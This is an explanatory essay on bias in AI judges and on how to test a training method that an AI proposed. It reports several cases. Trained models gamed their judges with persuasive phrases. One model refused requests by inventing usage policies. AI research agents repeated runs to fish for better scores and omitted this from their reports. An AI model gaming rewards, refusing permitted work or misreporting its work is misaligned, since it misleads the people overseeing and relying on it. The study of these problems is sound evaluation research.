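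A model that reads and judges its own solutions can fail in the same way as majority voting, which only compares answers. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school mathematics. The reward was the probability that the same model would answer "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?" Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly as high as with training on the true answers. With further training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, and the solutions filled up with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Adding three judges from other families made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse, because the model found phrases that raised most of the judges' scores.

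### Training on another model's verdicts

The same divergence appears when the judge and the trained model come from different families, so family preference isn't necessary for it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to a separate set of medical questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when Claude's peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, GPT-4o-mini's score had reached 72% while Claude's had fallen, and the gap had grown from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak.

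The initial gap may only mean that Claude is stricter. The widening is harder to explain that way, because a judge with a constant bias could shift a whole curve up or down but couldn't make one rise while the other fell. The researchers acknowledge that Claude's errors might have changed as the model's writing changed. They also left out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step so that the model couldn't rely on satisfying the same ones every time. This reduced the decline but didn't stop it.

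A second model isn't always a reliable outside standard. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen judges to imitate the scores of gpt-oss-120b, used those judges to train other models, and had gpt-oss-120b score the results. With judges that gave a score immediately, the training reward rose while gpt-oss-120b's scores fell. With judges that reasoned first, gpt-oss-120b's scores rose too, but the trained model was refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that prohibited it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate.

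Since gpt-oss-120b had taught the judges used in training, it could easily share their weaknesses. But the trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a small Llama model trained this way won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers found the trick by reading the outputs.

The criteria given to the judges can also bias the result. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare a medical model before and after training on a rubric. The judges preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier version on 78.4% when they didn't. Even a panel from three companies gave a misleading result when it used the same criteria as the training.

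### Whether the circle is vicious

*Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that if a model's judgement serves to justify other judgements of the same kind, neither a better model nor a better-calibrated judge can remove the circularity. This would be right if the judge's standard had no other support, but it can have independent support, such as tests of how well the judge agrees with people or answer keys. Calibration against such tests adds information that didn't come from the model.

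A judge that is lenient towards its own family rarely rejects the family's work, so a rejection is strong evidence of a flaw, even if the judge's approvals mean little (see the table at the start of this section). Claude Sonnet 5.5 marked its own family's texts down in Popov's experiment, so a rejection from it would be weaker evidence.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a case in which a compromised judge detected damage. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics for 300 steps with rewards from Doubao-mini, a ByteDance model. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the training judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a different family, then scored the model before and after training. Both judges applied criteria like those used in training, as well as doctor-written criteria that training had not used.

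| Judge | Change on training-style criteria | Change on the doctors' criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-lite | +17.7 points | −8.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +5.5 points | −28.1 points |

Doubao-lite correctly recorded a loss, but it was less than a third of the loss DeepSeek recorded. On the training-style criteria, even DeepSeek, the unrelated judge, recorded an improvement. Changing the criteria therefore did more to reveal the problem than changing the judge, though the new judge gave a much better estimate of its size. DeepSeek's verdicts also have some outside support, because on a separate set of medical answers it agreed with doctors almost as well as the doctors agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale up to 1).

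Outside checks can work even if they cover very little of the data. When Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in 1% of the judge's prompts, accuracy fell only slightly instead of collapsing, and with 10% it stayed stable. Shafayat and colleagues found that a small set of problems with known answers was enough to show when to stop training. In both cases the checked problems were the same kind of task as the unchecked ones, so the model could not easily learn to do well only on the checked ones. Known answers in mathematics would be a much weaker check on a model trained to write medical advice or research proposals. For that work, the closest equivalent is to have experts examine a random sample in depth, which helps only if they can recognise good work given enough time.

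## Using AI judges to assess a training method that an AI proposed

Suppose a language model proposes a new way to train chat models. Its developer trains one copy of a base model with the existing method and a second copy with the new one, and a judge from the proposer's family gives the second copy's answers a higher score. The developer has to work out whether the new method improved the model or only made it write answers that this judge scores highly. An answer key would settle this for mathematics or code, but the developer may want the method for medical advice or research planning, where no key exists.

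### What cancels in the comparison

Family preference alone does not spoil this comparison. A simple model of the score that judge $J$ gives model $M$ is:

$$\text{score}_J(M)=q(M)+a_J+\lambda_J\,\ell(M,J)$$

Here $q(M)$ is the model's true quality, $a_J$ is the judge's leniency towards all models, $\ell(M,J)$ is how closely the model's answers resemble the judge's own, and $\lambda_J$ is the number of points the judge adds for each unit of resemblance. Subtracting the old copy's score ($M_0$) from the new copy's ($M_1$) gives:

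$$\text{difference}=\underbrace{q(M_1)-q(M_0)}_{\text{real improvement}}+\lambda_J\underbrace{\left[\ell(M_1,J)-\ell(M_0,J)\right]}_{\text{change in likeness}}$$

The judge's leniency cancels out when the developer compares two copies of a model trained with different methods. Its bonus for models in its own family also cancels out, as long as both copies come from one base model and resemble the judge equally. If the judge adds four points to every model in its family, both copies gain four points and the measured difference between the methods stays correct. The bonus would bias a comparison between the new copy and another company's model.

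The bias from a change in how closely a model resembles the judge does not cancel out, and many ordinary training methods could cause such a change. The proposer might write the training answers itself, which was enough to make judges favour the resulting models in the preference-leakage experiments. It might filter human-written data by the probability it assigns to each text, and so keep texts to which related models also assign high probability. The method might also use verdicts from the proposer's model family as rewards.

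The proposer can benefit from the judge's bias without intending to. If it tries 20 equally good ideas, scores them with a judge from its own family and submits the winner, it will tend to submit the idea that most increased likeness to the judge. If the effect of likeness on the score varies between ideas with a standard deviation of two points, the winner will score about 3.7 points higher than the average idea.

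In the following invented case, both methods produce a model that gives an acceptable answer 60% of the time.

| | Old method | New method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Family judge | 64 | 69 | 5 |
| Outside judges | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Family judge minus outside judges | 4 | 9 | 5 |

The family judge scores the old copy 64 and the new copy 69, although the true quality of both is 60. Both scores include the usual family bonus of four points, and the new copy's extra five points come from its greater likeness to the judge. An evaluator who doesn't know the true quality can still estimate those five points by subtracting the outside judges' score difference from the family judge's: (69 − 64) − (60 − 60) = 5.

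### When the subtraction fails

The subtraction assumes that outside judges are equally accurate about both copies. Suppose the new method makes answers longer and tidier, and most model judges prefer such answers. The outside judges might then score the two copies 60 and 63. The subtraction would remove only two points as the effect of likeness and leave an apparent gain of three, although the true gain is still zero. Adding judges to the panel doesn't help if they share this preference.

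The subtraction can also hide a real gain. Suppose the new copy is five points better because it handles rare drug interactions that the outside judges can't assess. The outside judges would again give 60 and 60, and a family judge that can assess the interactions would give 64 and 69. These are the same scores as in the table, so model scores alone can't show whether the gain is real.

A third difficulty is that the bonus may shrink as the model improves. Suppose a judge accepts all the correct programs written by a model from its own family and 38% of the faulty ones, the rate at which GPT-5 accepted its own code that had failed tests. A model that is right 60% of the time would score 75.2%, and one that is right 70% of the time would score 81.4%. The judge's leniency makes a ten-point improvement look like 6.2 points, which makes the improvement harder to detect.

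Human labels can separate real gains from false ones, but it takes a lot of them. Statisticians usually plan for a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the methods are equal (95% confidence) and detects a real difference 80% of the time (80% power). If $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of acceptable answers, the number of labelled answers needed for each method is:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}\approx\frac{7.84\times 0.48}{0.05^2}\approx 1{,}500$$

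Detecting a five-point difference near 60% takes about 1,500 labels per method, and a two-point difference would take more than 9,000. If raters mislabel one answer in ten, a five-point difference shrinks to four in the measured results, and detecting it takes about 2,400 labels per method.

The developer needs fewer labels if both copies answer the same questions. If one copy succeeds and the other fails on 20% of the questions, about 620 questions are enough, which requires 1,240 labels instead of 3,000. At five minutes a label, that is still about 100 hours of a specialist's time. Developers therefore have a reason to rely on an AI judge instead, which makes the choice of judge important.

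### Whether a related judge knows better

Some researchers think a related model could be the best available judge, because a model may have information about itself that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested for such information by asking models to predict their own behaviour. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on examples of how it responds to prompts, then asked it to predict its responses to prompts from other datasets, such as whether its answer would be an even number or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking option. They also trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same kind and number of examples of Llama's behaviour. Llama's predictions of its own behaviour were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's predictions of Llama's behaviour.

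In a second experiment, the researchers further fine-tuned a model that predicted itself well, to change its behaviour without giving it any new facts about itself. Its predictions followed the new behaviour. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to question a model after a new training method has changed it.

Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, lists later work that supports the same conclusion. In a 2025 study, models explained their own internals better than other models did, even when the other models were more capable. Two 2026 studies, one by Ward and one by Li, Ye and Steinhardt, found a similar advantage.

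However, predicting a model's behaviour is a different task from judging its quality. A judge can know that a model will recommend a certain drug without knowing whether the drug is safe. The ability Binder and colleagues found was also narrow. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%. Even the trained models failed when the prediction depended on a long output such as a story, and judges mostly have to grade long outputs.

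Llama had the advantage when predicting its own behavior, but that advantage may not extend to other models in its family. A judge from the proposer's family has different weights from the newly trained model, so it is more like GPT-4o, the outside observer, unless closely related models share some of the access a model has to itself.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that researchers need to control for how similar two models are before they credit one of them with special access to itself. A model could predict another well simply because the two would answer alike. If similarity explains a model's advantage at predicting itself, other models from the same family would share some of that advantage. The same similarity would also make them bad at catching the model's mistakes, because they would give the same wrong answers.

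Garg makes a similar case against related judges. If the best monitor shares its base model with the model under test, it may also share that model's dispositions, values and blind spots. Developers now deliberately train their models' characters, so a related judge could inherit a whole outlook as well as the mistakes that earlier studies measured.

Garg tested part of this in November 2026 by training models to have different characters and having them score the same stories. A judge's character affected its scores. Judges only slightly favoured stories by models that shared their character or family, and they were no better at recognising the character of a model from their own family.

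These results give neither side much support. Related models should have been better at recognising an author's character if they had special insight into one another, and should have shown a larger preference for their own kind if a shared character produced strong favouritism. However, the evidence comes from stories, which have no clear equivalent of a wrong drug dose that two related models both accept as correct. The more practical finding is that character changes scores. If the developer also applies the new training method to its judge, or replaces the judge with a newer model halfway through the comparison, the scores could change even if the answers don't.

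*EigenBench* (2025) ranks models by how well their behaviour follows a written set of values. It gives more weight to the verdicts of higher-ranked models, on the premise that models which follow the values better are also better at judging whether others do. This is sensible if the premise holds, but if several models from the same family overrate one another, the weighting would give the whole family more influence over the result.

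It is probably best to use a related judge to predict what the new model will do, and an unrelated one to check whether its answers are right. In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026), of the research organisation Transluce, proposes training an overseer on a large collection of experiments on the model it oversees, then on oversight tasks with verified answers. This is meant to give the overseer detailed knowledge of the model even if the two are unrelated. The paper is a research plan, published in July 2026, so it isn't yet evidence that such an overseer would do better than a related judge.

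### How AI companies and evaluators handle the problem

The most direct way to avoid relying on a judge is to measure what the method achieves. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI did this for methods invented by AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of GPU time to develop a new technique for the later stages of training. Epoch compared the improvement with that of SDPO, a technique from a human-written paper that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but this fell to 15% after Epoch accounted for the method slowing training and excluded gains that broke the task's terms. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

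The models' reports gave a different impression. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. Both reports also made the methods sound newer than they were. A judge that scored these proposals from their write-ups could have been badly wrong even if it had no preference for its own model family.

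The repeated runs show that measured gains can also be misleading. Epoch's researchers caught the problem by checking each result against what the models had done.

OpenRSI, an early-stage benchmark, also has AI agents improve existing training recipes, and it uses fixed checking programs to score each result against the human recipe the agent started from. A single run of one sample task takes 18,432 hours of Nvidia H100 time, so few people can afford to repeat it often enough to average out chance.

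People can grade results that no program can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a study from July 2026, AI agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. The authors know the problem better than almost anyone, and no model's preferences affect the grade. But they have spent months on one solution and may undervalue a different one, which would be a human version of self-preference.

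IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic used its own models to measure how much of its research AI leads. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026. Claude investigated how much of each kind of task AI had done, and separate Claude models then rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

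These ratings measure who did the work, not how well it was done, so the findings on self-preference don't transfer directly. The 26% figure is still sensitive to small changes in the raters' standard. More than 90% of the work was rated "AI collaboration" or higher, so nearly two thirds of it was at the level just below "AI-led". A slightly more generous rater could have moved many of those tasks up. If the standard stayed constant, the rise since February is more trustworthy than the 26% itself, for the reason given above. That would require the raters and the style of the records to have stayed the same. Human ratings of a random sample of the tasks would show how far the Claude ratings can be trusted.

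Anthropic relies partly on Petri, the auditing tool described at the start, for safety tests. Averaging the scores of one Claude judge and two outside judges, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, would cut the false gain in the invented example from 5 points to about 1.7.

Anthropic also released a tool called Bloom in December 2025. A researcher describes a behaviour, and Bloom writes test scenarios for it, runs them and has a model judge score the results. Anthropic's demonstration included self-preference, and Bloom reproduced a result from the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the document that reports a model's safety tests), in which Sonnet 4.5 showed the least self-preference of the models compared. With more reasoning, the older Claude Sonnet 4 favoured itself less, mainly because it identified the conflict of interest and declined to judge. A model can do that only when it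 can identify one of the options as its own. A good result on this test is therefore weak evidence that blind grading is unbiased, because style and shared mistakes can affect the verdict without the judge identifying any conflict.

Companies have also begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In September 2026, Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Their work would include tracking figures such as the share of research led by AI. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

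An outside evaluator can read the training logs, find out which models wrote the data and see results that the company left out of its report. Anyone would need this information to tell whether a method had made a model more like its judge. But the evaluators' verdict may not be independent if they use the company's own model to help read thousands of transcripts, because a model from the same family is then helping to judge the results.

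Warnings about this bias also appear in general business advice. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google warns in its guidance on auditing model judges that they may give higher scores to responses from related models.

### A test for an AI-proposed method

The developer in the opening example could get a much more reliable answer by planning the test before training starts. The steps below address the errors described so far, and most take few resources compared with training.

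The judges and the human raters should not know which method produced an answer, or that an AI proposed one of the methods. They should also not see the proposer's report, since such reports can make a weak method look better than it is. The developer can check separately whether labels affect the ratings by swapping "existing method" and "AI-proposed method" on identical answers, as in the label experiments described earlier. In *Do LLMs have opinions about other LLMs*, for instance, the label is the name of the coding agent that supposedly wrote a piece of code.

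No judge in the final test should have had any part in the training. This rules out models that supplied rewards, wrote or filtered training data, or helped the proposer choose among its ideas, because otherwise the evaluation is circular. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes an extreme example. Zhong had Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and trained it on those ratings 60 times from the same starting point. The resulting models behaved very differently. Some claimed to have feelings, one wrote strings of hyphenated words, and one wrote that its draft deserved "a full Band 10/10". Zhong calls it a toy project, but it illustrates the problem, since the ratings that shaped these models would be useless for deciding which of them was best.

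A family judge can stay in the test if it had no part in the training and doesn't decide the result, because the gap between its scores and the outside judges' scores is informative.

The developer also needs control models. One is the copy trained with the existing method, which should get the same amount of computing time and the same number of attempts as the new copy. A more unusual control would test directly whether likeness to the judge raises scores. Another model rewrites the old training answers in the family judge's style without changing their content, and the developer trains a third copy on them with the old method. If the family judge also gives this copy about 69, style alone can account for the apparent gain. If it gives 64, the gain has another cause, perhaps shared mistakes or a real improvement. The rewriting may slightly change the quality of the training answers, so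 people should label a sample of this copy's answers too.

The developer should train several models with each method. If true quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the difference between one run of each method has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points from chance alone. Averaging three runs of each method would reduce that to about 1.2. The developer should report all the runs, which also prevents the selective reporting that Epoch found.

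The test needs human labels, and the labelled sample has to include answers from both copies. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, reports a way to correct judges' scores based on how often each judge accepts good outputs and rejects bad ones. With only five human-labelled datasets, the correction reduced the largest error to 1.2%, about half that of the best panel of 14 models.

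Such a correction can fail here if the labels come only from the old copy. Suppose the family judge in the invented example accepts 95% of good answers from both copies. To arrive at scores of 64 and 69, it must accept 17.5% of the old copy's bad answers and 30% of the new copy's. An evaluator who measured the 17.5% on the old copy and applied it to the new one would estimate the new copy's quality as:

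$$\frac{0.69-0.175}{0.95-0.175}\approx 0.66$$

The true figure is 0.60. The correction increased the false gain from five points to more than six because the judge's error rate rose when the model changed. Labels from the new copy would show the higher rate.

Finally, before anyone sees a score, the developer should write down how it will decide, including the exact instructions for the judges. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, found that judges become more lenient about a rule when it is part of a longer list. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked only a rule against regulated advice, it decided that an answer about giving melatonin to a ten-year-old broke the rule. Given the full list of rules, it found no violation. The effect grew with the length of the list in every model they tested, so someone who could choose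 the list after seeing the results might be able to change which method wins. The wording of criteria also matters, because judges over-rated their own outputs slightly more on criteria that describe faults.

The plan should also include what each pattern of results would mean. The table shows the new copy's lead, in points, over the old copy.

| Human labels | Family judge | Outside judges | Likely explanation |
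|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +5 | 0 | Likeness to the family judge |
| 0 | +5 | +5 | A taste or mistake that all the judges share |
| +5 | +5 | 0 | A real gain that the outside judges miss |
| +5 | 0 | 0 | A real gain that all the judges miss |
| +5 | +5 | +5 | A real gain |

A reasonable rule would be to adopt the new method only if the 95% confidence interval for its lead, as measured by human labels, is entirely above zero. With the 620 shared questions from the earlier calculation, the interval extends about 3.5 points in each direction, so a lead of four points would pass and a lead of three would not. If the lead falls short, the developer may want to label more answers, which is fine if it set the number of extra labels and a stricter threshold in advance. If it keeps adding labels until the new method passes, a method with no real advantage will pass far more often than the 5% false-alarm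 rate suggests.
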